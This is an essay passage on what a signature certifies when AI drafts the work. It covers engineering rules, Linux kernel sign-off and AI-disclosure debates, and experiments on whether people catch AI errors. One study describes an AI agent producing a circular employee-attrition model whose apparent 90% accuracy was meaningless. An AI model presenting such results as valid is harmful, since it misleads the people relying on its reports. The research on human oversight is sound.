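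The Board gives two different answers about disclosure. In its discussion, it says that AI had "fundamentally shaped" the documents and that this warranted disclosure under the duty to give credit for engineering work. But in its formal conclusion, it says that Engineer A had no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client about the AI use unless the contract required it, and that engineers should consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

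Disclosure would have let the client decide how closely to examine the plans, or hire another engineer to replace Engineer B's review. This is a better reason for disclosure than the duty to give credit, which is a weak basis because a drafting tool does not benefit from credit.

For that purpose, though, "I used AI" would have been of little use to the client, who most needed to know how thoroughly Engineer A had checked the work. The statement is equally true of the report, which Engineer A checked thoroughly, and of the plans, which Engineer A barely checked. Compliance with the rule on responsible charge also depends on whether the engineer directed and checked the work before sealing it, not on whether they disclosed the AI.

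### North Carolina's reproduction test

At least one of the state boards that license engineers has written guidance on AI. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) requires engineers and surveyors who use AI to remain in responsible charge of the whole job and to be able to reproduce the AI's output without any AI program.

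The other expectations follow the work from beginning to end:

- **Before using AI**, they should already be competent in that type of project through education and experience, and should verify that the data they give the AI are accurate and complete.
- **While the work is under way**, they should supervise it directly, with the authority to change or reject it.
- **When it is finished**, they should understand the results and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.
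- **For the record**, they should keep the inputs, outputs, calculations and drawings, along with notes on how they assessed the tool and validated its results.

The reproduction test is useful because someone who can do a calculation without AI has a good chance of recognising a wrong answer, and can't claim that the tool's work was beyond them. However, the test covers only ability, so an engineer who could reproduce a calculation but never checks one meets this requirement without meeting the one to validate the output.

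It may also rule out some safe uses of AI, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Suppose an AI system searches through thousands of pipe layouts and finds one that needs a third less pipe. An engineer might be able to prove with standard calculations that the layout is safe, but might never have found it alone. The engineer can reproduce the calculations that justify the layout, but perhaps not the layout itself. Whether the engineer passes depends on which of these counts as the "output", and the guidelines leave that open.

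The records are probably the most practical part. If a pumping station fails, the state board can ask to see what the engineer gave the AI, what the AI produced and what the engineer did with it. An engineer without such records would have trouble proving responsible charge. If Engineer A had kept them, no one would have had to infer from the errors how brief the review of the plans was.

### What a Linux sign-off certifies

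Software developers also sign their work, but the best-known software sign-off, used for the Linux kernel, carries a very different promise. Developers around the world propose changes, called patches, to the kernel, which is the core of the Linux operating system, and maintainers decide which ones to accept. Each patch has a line that reads "Signed-off-by" followed by the developer's name.

Developers who add a "Signed-off-by" line to a patch certify that they wrote it or otherwise have the right to pass it on as open-source software, according to Android's *Sign your work*, which copies the Linux kernel's text. The formal version of this statement is the Developer's Certificate of Origin. It covers the code's origin and licence, not whether the code works. A developer who signs a buggy patch has made no false statement, provided they had the right to submit it.

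The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, which came with version 7.0 in 2026, bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line because only humans can legally certify the origin of code. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. The rule adds a duty of review that the certificate itself doesn't contain.

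Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code, says yes to Copilot* recounts a warning from the software company Red Hat that developers can't really guarantee where a model's output comes from, because language models learn from vast amounts of open-source code, some of it under restrictive licences. Reading a function can show a developer that it works, but not whether the model copied it. Searching for identical code online, as Engineer A did with phrases in the report, would find only some copies.

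Other projects have been stricter. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, another operating system, classes them as "tainted" and accepts them only with written approval from its core developers, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). These policies spare honest contributors from certifying something they can't know, but do little about contributors who don't disclose that they used AI.

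The current Linux kernel document has more detailed instructions for AI assistants that look for bugs than for the humans who sign. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant must try to build a demonstration that triggers it. It must write a fix, test it, state plainly what it could not test and leave the result for a person to review. It must never send anything itself. The document's reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

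The person who submits AI-generated code has only to "review" it, with no indication of whether that means reading every line, running the code or testing it with unusual inputs. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, has partly clarified this by saying he expects contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. This is a demanding standard, but a maintainer can't tell from a patch whether its author understands the code.

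### The Assisted-by tag

The kernel's developers also tried to make AI use visible. In 2025 it emerged that Sasha Levin, an Nvidia engineer and kernel maintainer, had submitted a patch without disclosing that a language model had written all of it, including the description. The code worked but slowed the kernel in some respect, which nobody noticed in review or testing. Tom's Hardware reports that Torvalds admitted the patch had not been properly reviewed, partly because it was not labeled as AI-written.

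This is the best argument for disclosure, because reviewers who know that AI wrote something can look for the mistakes AI tends to make. But it is only one case, and reviewers also miss slowdowns in code that people wrote.

The developers then had to decide what counts as using AI. LWN, a news site that covers Linux, reported that Levin asked whether a tool that only completes lines of code would require disclosure. Another developer, Steven Rostedt, suggested that people disclose whenever AI creates an algorithm for them. At the kernel's annual Maintainers Summit that year, the participants agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin offered to write this down but did not promise to enforce it.

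The argument continued in January 2026, when Dave Hansen of Intel and Lorenzo Stoakes of Oracle disagreed about how aggressively to police AI. Stoakes wanted language aimed at "AI slop" (careless machine-made submissions). Torvalds called the debate over bans "pointless posturing" and said that people who send slop would not label it anyway.

The compromise was a second line on the patch naming the tool and the model, such as "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus". Its stated purpose was to track the changing role of AI in kernel development, and it did not certify that anyone had checked the code. Leaving it out could make maintainers less willing to accept a patch.

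The "Assisted-by" tag named the model for only a few months. In July 2026 Brauner (2026), in the patch *coding-assistants*, shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM" because naming the model gave software companies free advertising. Layton proposed dropping the requirement, since not everyone followed it and nobody had a clear use for the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, objected in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. He wanted AI-assisted patches marked so that he could review them accordingly, and said that if people lied about it, "that's on them".

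In another message in that thread, someone asked how much help should trigger the tag. If it covered both a patch that AI wrote in one attempt and an AI-written patch that the developer had carefully reviewed, it had the same weakness as telling Engineer A's client that "AI" was involved.

Low compliance was a bigger problem. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites LWN's count that 1,884 of 18,533 changes, about 10%, carried the tag during most of the version 7.3 development cycle. Dave Airlie, a maintainer, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash.

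So few changes were tagged that a missing tag was only weak evidence that a change had been made without AI. If AI helped with half of all the changes, about 44% of the untagged ones were AI-assisted. A reviewer who checked untagged changes less carefully would often have been wrong to do so.

The Maintainers Summit agreed on 8 October 2026 to drop the requirement, and Kroah-Hartman came to support removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Another developer, Laurent Pinchart, replied that the project should still set clear expectations even if some people ignored them. Torvalds answered sarcastically that developers should then also give up compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, and write those instructions themselves.

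Torvalds's comparison of AI to compilers is a good argument against banning a tool but a weaker one against disclosure. A compiler translates what the programmer wrote, while a language model working from a short request also decides much of what the program will do. Torvalds seems to accept this difference in practice, since he expects programmers to understand what an AI writes for them, though few read what their compiler produces.

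Pinchart was right that people can have a duty that others ignore. A lawyer still has to read the cases even if half the profession doesn't. But disclosure depends more than checking does on what others do. Checking a patch makes it safer even if nobody else checks theirs, while reviewers can take a missing label to mean that no AI was used only if nearly everyone who uses AI adds one.

The current document no longer has a section on the tag. Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, and the suggestion at the Summit was to put this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that if somebody later finds a terrible defect, it will be hard to tell whether AI introduced it. The cover letter informs the reviewer, which was Kroah-Hartman's original concern, but it is less useful to someone investigating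 a failure years later.

Levin's change also left the separate *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* unchanged. These apply when a tool, rather than someone who signed off, created a meaningful amount of a contribution. Contributors who used a tool to find a problem should still mention the tool in the changelog. Reviewers use AI too. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes developers running several leading models on each patch and comparing the results to weed out false findings. A human still has to sign off on a patch, even if one AI wrote it and others reviewed it.

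### Doctors, auditors and researchers

Doctors, auditors and researchers also put their names to work that AI can draft. Their regulators and journals may require more or less than engineering bodies do, but responsible charge, the engineering standard, is a useful test of what a signature could mean in these fields.

A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note of a consultation is better placed than most signers to check it, because she asked the questions, made the diagnosis and chose the treatment, and the AI only wrote them down. If she reads the note soon afterwards, she will probably notice a wrong drug, but she is less likely to notice that it omits an allergy the patient mentioned in passing. If the AI also suggests the diagnosis, then as well as reading the note she has to examine the evidence and consider what else could explain it, so that she is in charge of the decision.

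The partner who signs an audit opinion usually has less first-hand knowledge of the invoices and contracts than the junior staff who examine most of them. This arrangement could still meet a standard like responsible charge, which allows other people to make decisions under supervision. But if an AI agent replaces the junior staff, the partner loses the people who could say that a supplier's paperwork looked odd. The partner could decide in advance what the agent should test, then trace some of its findings back to the original documents. These spot checks would reveal common errors but could easily miss a single false record.

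Researchers can often do better, because they can open every reference and rerun the analysis. A co-author who understands only part of the paper will find this harder. North Carolina's test would be useful here too, since an author who can't explain a method without asking the AI can't vouch for it. The kernel project's reason for keeping AI agents from signing also applies to naming them as authors of a paper, since an AI system can't certify that the research is sound.

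### What each signature promises

The engineering and software rules are easier to compare next to the US federal rule for court filings.

| Who signs | What the signature certifies | Review of AI work | Disclosure of AI use | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer, or a party without one | The claims have support, as far as a reasonable inquiry shows | Reasonable in the circumstances | Depends on the court | Sanctions such as fines |
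| A licensed engineer, under the NSPE opinion | The engineer directed and controlled the work | At least as thorough as for human work, with involvement throughout | Required only if the contract says so, but advisable | The opinion sets none |
| An engineer or surveyor in North Carolina | The licensee was in responsible charge | Covers work in progress and the final product; licensee must be able to reproduce the output without AI | No stated duty to tell the client, but detailed records | The guidelines set none |
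| A person submitting a Linux patch | The person has the right to submit the code | Covers all AI-generated code | Suggested in the cover letter | No fixed penalty, but maintainers can refuse the patch |

All of these rules require a human to answer for the work, and none lowers the standard because an AI did it. They differ most in what the human vouches for. For example, an engineer could honestly add a Linux sign-off to AI-generated code that they could never seal as a design.

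The rules are vaguest about what counts as a review. Two developers can both say they reviewed a 500-line patch, even if one read it in ten minutes and the other spent a day trying to break it. A minimum number of hours wouldn't help much, because people can spend hours looking at the wrong things. North Carolina's requirement that engineers be able to answer questions about their decisions is more promising, because a client or maintainer can test it. Someone could have asked Engineer A why the plans had no safety features at a particular point, and a failure to answer would have suggested that the review was inadequate.

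A rule also doesn't show whether people follow it. The Assisted-by tag is a rare case where outsiders could count visible compliance, and only about a tenth of the changes carried it. Nobody can count reviews this way, because a Signed-off-by line looks the same whether the developer studied the code or never opened it.

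## Experiments on whether people notice errors in delegated work

Signing off on work doesn't show how closely someone checked it, so experimenters plant errors and record what people do before they approve the output. They have done this with AI-written code, job applications, school marks and medical images. In most of these experiments, people missed many of the errors. The results are less clear on whether better AI makes people more careless.

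### Complacency and bias

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry that people miss errors in delegated work back to Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. In the 1990s, experiments by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues showed that people may monitor a machine less closely when it is reliable.

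Automation complacency is a loss of watchfulness. It often occurs together with automation bias, the habit of following the machine instead of one's own judgment. Researchers can detect complacency from time spent and eye movements, and bias from answers that shift toward the machine's wrong one. If an experiment records only the answer, they can't tell whether someone failed to look or looked and deferred to the machine.

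### Silent defects in code

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming six short tasks to do with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, a bug that passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

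In one task, the code had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds. With the silent defect, the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. Most of those who failed had tried to check. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

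| How the attempt ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the bug but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the bug but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the bug | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a specific requirement. Some of these participants asked the agent to check its own work, which is like the analyst asking her agent whether the report is accurate. Another five had the evidence on the screen but didn't realize what it meant. The analyst would likewise have missed the error if she had opened the source, read "3 percent" and moved on.

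Some bugs were much harder to catch than others. Nine of the 12 people who got the refund bug fixed it, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling bug that merged back-to-back classes into one. The code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Haste doesn't explain the difference, because people spent longer on the scheduling task, an average of 8.7 minutes against 6.1 for the refunds. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which bugs the researchers chose, and isn't a general rate at which people catch AI errors.

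It's also harder to call someone negligent for missing a bug that 11 out of 12 people missed than for missing one that most people caught. The 11 aren't automatically excused, since they all could have tried two classes that meet at the same minute. But such a high failure rate suggests that telling people to be careful would not have been enough.

### Skill and recent failures

As one would expect, more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact percentages mean little, because only six participants were beginners and only seven were advanced.

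Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, though a study this small could easily miss a modest benefit. A plausible explanation is that using an agent teaches people how to get work out of it, but not the subject knowledge they need to judge that work. In interviews before the experiment, one regular user of AI said that "my coding skills are getting rusty". If that is common, heavy users may be losing the skill they need to catch the agent's mistakes, much as Bainbridge feared.

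After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. Their success rate with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They more often tested something relevant and understood the result, though they didn't check more often. One participant said the feedback suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Few offices give staff that hint, so the first-round results are probably closer to ordinary work.

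The order of the tasks seemed to matter too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people alert and that a single success may undo this.

This result is weak, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. Six people made all 11 attempts, and one more fix would have doubled the rate. The explanation also doesn't quite fit the other figures. Participants fixed about two in five silent defects when these came before the visible failure in a round. If alertness simply wore off after a success, performance should have fallen back to about that level, but it fell far below it.

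### Confidence is a poor sign of checking

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. Participants gave a rating of 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for the silent defects participants fixed and 4.12 for those they didn't. Learning about their mistakes between rounds barely lowered participants' confidence in the second round.

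Passing checks and tidy code gave participants a reason to feel confident, but both were present whether or not a bug remained. A client who asks the analyst "Are you sure?" may therefore get a sincere yes that is almost no evidence that the report is right.

Time spent was a better indicator of whether participants dealt with a silent defect successfully. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they succeeded and 5.8 when they didn't. Part of this gap is the time it takes to repair a bug after finding it, so it doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have led to success. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

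People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence, but only when compared with their own usual ratings. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. Comparing ratings between people did not help, because a person who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more. An analyst who feels she was less thorough than usual has reason to take that seriously, but her manager can't learn which of two analysts is more careful by asking both to rate themselves.

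Confidence also did not match quality in a longer and more realistic task. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals half an hour and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, a fact stated in the instructions. Without intervention, the agent created a proxy for leaving from the same variables it then used to predict that proxy. The resulting model appeared to be about 90% accurate or better, but its accuracy was meaningless because the reasoning was circular.

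Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. People who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution, so how complete the work looked was a poor guide to whether it was valid. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's choices, so they had finished less when time ran out.

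With only 20 participants, the study is better suited to suggesting explanations than to confirming them. Its advantage is that the agent made the mistake itself, rather than the researchers planting it, although they chose a task on which they knew the agent would go wrong.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people try less hard when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew how good each one was at maths.

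He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. They judged the first four applications without AI and the next eight with it, and learned after each whether they had been correct. The analysis covers the last 32, for which they got no feedback. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

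The table adds the effects he estimated to the averages for recruiters without AI. The accuracy score also accounts for how confident the recruiters were in each decision.

| AI support | Correct decisions | Accuracy score (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| Right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
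| Always right | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the weaker AI did better than those with the stronger one because they stayed engaged. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", but the statistics in Dell'Acqua's paper are less clear. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). If the two AIs had the same effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about half the time. The difference in the accuracy score is borderline, with p between 0.05 and 0.06, and only the difference in time is clear.

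Even the time recruiters spent on each application isn't evidence that good AI makes people try less than they would on their own. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% AI took ten seconds longer. The mediocre AI seems to have made people slow down, perhaps because they had to weigh advice they didn't fully trust. The difference is still evidence that effort depends on the quality of the AI.

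Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration: is it better when the human is asleep at the wheel?*, raises the more damaging objection that the recruiters intervened too much and the firm should have left them out. Recruiters using the 85% AI would have scored about 85% if they had simply followed it, but they scored about 74%. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because the descriptions of the two AIs differed only slightly. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some".

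The recruiters with the perfect AI support his point. They knew it was right more than 99% of the time, but they overruled it often enough that their own accuracy was about 85%. Experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI than inexperienced ones did, but they got most of the benefit from the 75% AI. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced people are more inclined to think for themselves, which helps only if the AI makes mistakes they can recognise.

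So the duty to check an AI's work can't require people to overrule it on a hunch. The recruiters had little evidence to judge by, since a CV provides only limited evidence of mathematical ability. The consulting analyst is in a better position because she can open the source and see that the figure is wrong.

### The same mistake under two labels

These findings don't show that people are more forgiving of an AI than of a human colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this by varying only whether they attributed a mistake to a colleague or an AI system. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer,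 which deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers randomly chose which source to name to each teacher, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

With the harsh proposal, teachers' grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had made the proposal, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. With the lenient proposal, the gaps were 1.9 points for the colleague and 1.8 for the AI, and the difference was not statistically significant.

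The effect of the label is real but small compared with the effect of seeing a proposed grade at all. A teacher who left the proposed grade alone would have been 3 points off. On average, teachers closed only about half of that gap when the grade was too harsh and less than half when it was too lenient, whoever had supposedly proposed it. Most of the remaining error would have occurred without any AI. People tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, and a junior colleague's draft can have this effect as easily as an agent's.

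Goulas and colleagues also asked the teachers what they thought of the grader. In the harsh case, opinions about its ability statistically accounted for 73% of the effect of the AI label, and opinions about its responsibility for 47%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added. Teachers who thought the grader was capable and accountable let more of its harsh grade stand.

The percentages make this explanation look stronger than it is. The teachers gave these opinions after grading, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. On average, they also rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both cases, though by less when the grade was harsh. This fits poorly with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more competent. The effect was larger among teachers who were younger, more highly educated or more confident with technology. Some of these group differences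 are uncertain, but they give a firm little reason to assume that its most enthusiastic AI users will be the best at checking the AI's work.

### When the AI flags nothing

Radiologists' eye movements show in more detail what people stop looking at. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the gaze of ten readers from the British breast screening programme as they examined mammograms. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience.

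AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI failed to flag cancers, mammogram readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at fewer points in the image and for less time. False alarms did less harm, and according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the readers handled them well even though they spent less time looking.

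A false alarm marks a spot that an expert reader can examine and dismiss, but if the AI misses a cancer, nothing in the image prompts the reader to look again. The programmers had the same difficulty with code that passed its checks, as did the analyst with page 19.

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that expertise only partly protects people against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and a product that was wrong in 12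 of 40 cases would probably soon lose its users' trust.

### Experiments in which AI helped

Other studies of the same kind of work found a benefit. Iversen (2025), in *AI system found to boost mammo lesion detection without increasing reading time*, describes twelve radiologists who read 150 mammography cases, half of them with cancer, both with and without AI. Their overall accuracy in detecting cancer improved with AI. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that with AI they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. However, *Sharper Screening* notes that sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers correctly clear) were similar with and without AI.

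The study describes this way of looking as a more efficient search, which is true if the AI has marked the right places. But any cancer the AI has missed is in the part of the image that now gets less attention. The same habit could explain both the improvement in this study and the missed cancers in Taib's experiment.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) reports both a benefit and a harm from using AI. Eight pathologists examined 115 slides of throat tissue twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. With AI, their accuracy on invasive cancer rose from 90.2% to 92.7%. They missed the cancer in 35 of 312 readings of cancerous slides with AI, compared with about 54 without it, as estimated from their sensitivity.

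In 19 of those 35 misses, the AI had also been wrong. These 19 misses involved only six slides, and on four of them at least one pathologist had found the cancer when working alone. The AI had marked its predictions for all six slides as low-confidence, but less experienced pathologists followed some of them. In most of the other misses, the AI had correctly identified the cancer and the pathologist had overruled it. AI help therefore prevented more mistakes than it caused, but it could still harm a patient whose cancer the pathologist would have found unaided.

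People can be more suspicious of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review first readings, done by either an AI or another radiologist, of 220 women's mammograms. The odds that a reviewer corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Reviewers also corrected more errors when they knew who had done the first reading (19%) than when they didn't (14%).

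This is the opposite of what the Greek teachers did with harsh grades. One reason may be that the radiologists were mostly correcting the AI's false alarms, which Taib's readers also handled well. Greater scrutiny didn't produce better results. Final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time when the AI went first and 85.0% when a human did, because the AI raised more false alarms and the reviewers removed only some of them.

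### What planted errors can't show

The percentages from these experiments don't carry over to ordinary work, and the reasons don't all point the same way.

Errors were far more common in these experiments than in ordinary work. In the coding study, the agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks. In the 2025 mammography study, half the cases had cancer, compared with 0.6% in ordinary screening, according to Sossavi and colleagues. People who often run into problems have reason to stay alert, so the experiments may make people look more vigilant than they are at work.

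The sessions were also short. The analyst stopped opening sources over the course of a year, which a two-hour experiment can't reproduce. People may begin to trust suggestions after ten correct ones in a row, and they might trust them more after a thousand.

Low stakes probably made participants check less carefully than they would if errors had serious consequences. A participant in the coding study said the tasks "felt low stakes" and didn't seem to deserve much effort. The Greek teachers' reward was a donation of half a euro to charity. An engineer who could lose a licence might check much harder, but these experiments don't establish whether accountability and incentives restore checking.

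The AI systems are also out of date. Dell'Acqua's recruiters used prediction programs from before 2022, and Dissanayake and colleagues wrote their agent's bugs themselves. A current coding agent would probably not forget to subtract refunds in a short program. It is more likely to make mistakes when the instructions are ambiguous or the job is large, and these may be harder to spot than any in the studies. The finding that people rely on visible signs of success should hold true for longer than the percentages, because it depends more on the people than on the model.

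Most of these studies also lack a comparison with human work. Nobody in the coding study reviewed a colleague's code, and programmers miss bugs in each other's code too. The study shows that people overlook silent defects in work they delegated to an AI, but not that they would have done better with a human assistant. The two experiments that made this comparison, with the teachers and with Sossavi's radiologists, had different results.

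### Fewer errors, each harder to catch

If an AI makes errors in a share *e* of its outputs, and the person checking catches a share *c* of them, then *e* × (1 − *c*) of the outputs reach the client with an error. A better AI lowers *e*, but it may also lower *c*, because people may become complacent and have less incentive to check.

The catch rate can fall even if people check as carefully as before, because better systems may stop making the obvious mistakes first. Suppose an agent makes 12 errors like the refund bug and 12 like the scheduling bug, and people catch them at the rates in the coding study. They catch nine of the refund errors and one of the scheduling errors, so 14 errors get through. If a new version of the agent never makes the refund error, people catch one error in 12. The catch rate drops from 42% to 8%, even though the number of errors that get through falls from 14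 to 11.

The client is better off with the new agent as long as the remaining errors cost no more than the old ones, which isn't guaranteed. Someone using the program would probably notice a missing refund eventually, but a subtle mistake in a forecast may go unnoticed until the warehouse has been built.

If people check a more accurate agent less carefully, more errors can reach clients, but only if the agent is still wrong often enough. Suppose the old agent was wrong 20% of the time and people caught 60% of its errors, so 8% of the work reached clients with an error. If the new agent is wrong 15% of the time and people catch only 20% of its errors, that share rises to 12%. If the new agent is wrong less than 8% of the time, fewer errors reach clients than before, even if nobody checks.

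People can therefore become worse at catching errors even as fewer errors get through, so a falling catch rate doesn't prove that delegation has become more dangerous. The analyst's firm might send out fewer wrong reports every year while its analysts become steadily less likely to find the figure on page 19. The firm's falling error rate would not prove that the people who sign the reports can still check them.

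## Experiments on whether accountability, incentives and warnings restore checking

Courts, licensing boards and employers expect people to check more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. Psychologists began testing this on users of automated aids in the 1990s. Accountability, money and warnings can each help people catch more of a machine's errors, but some forms of these measures make no difference, and people still miss many errors even with the more effective ones.

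### Accountability in simulated cockpits

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka shows how people behave when they are under no special pressure to be accurate. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and some gauges, and had to press a button when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

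The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed 2.4 of them on average, and students without it missed 0.2. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.9 of these instructions on average, and only one student followed none. The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the group without it.

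In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability would reduce such errors. Students made fewer of them when they expected to be held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their responses, but not when they expected to be held accountable for speed or for staying on target.

What people expect to answer for probably matters because they direct their attention to it. Someone who must answer for accuracy throughout the flight has to look for events the aid missed, while someone who must answer only for a final decision can concentrate on defending it, and "the aid recommended it" may seem a good enough defence. If the consulting analyst expects her client to ask only why she recommended building, she can prepare by rereading the agent's persuasive argument, but if she expects a partner to compare her figures with their sources,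 she has to open the sources herself.

Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may do very little to make them check an AI's recommendations. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who first read that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more, but those who read that they were responsible for the decision did not. Participants who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants.

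Professionals may also respond less to accountability than students do. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in a simulator did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but this may be because careful people are more inclined to feel accountable. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's demand for an explanation may have added little. The same could be true of lawyers and engineers who already risk their licences.

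Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, notes that in earlier studies the researcher acted as an authority figure and stayed in the room. He had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an automated partner, without an authority figure present. He told half of them to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed on three of eleven measures, which he calls inconclusive. He adds that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants an analyst to stay careful for a year.

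### Answering for results or for reasoning

An institution can hold people accountable for their results or for how they reached them. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* compared the two in a ten-month tournament with more than a thousand forecasters and no AI. Forecasters held accountable for accuracy were more accurate than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) had people justify a random selection of their judgements, which made them less confident but no more accurate.

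Professional rules mostly concern the process, such as a lawyer's reasonable inquiry or an engineer's control over the design. This is fairer than judging people by outcomes, because a careful person can still be unlucky. Outcomes are also slow to arrive in many jobs. The analyst's client will not know for a year or two whether the warehouse was a mistake, but the firm can check in a minute whether the growth figure matches its source. However, the forecasting result suggests that asking someone to describe their method may be a weak way to improve it.

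### Puzzles with an assistant that is sometimes wrong

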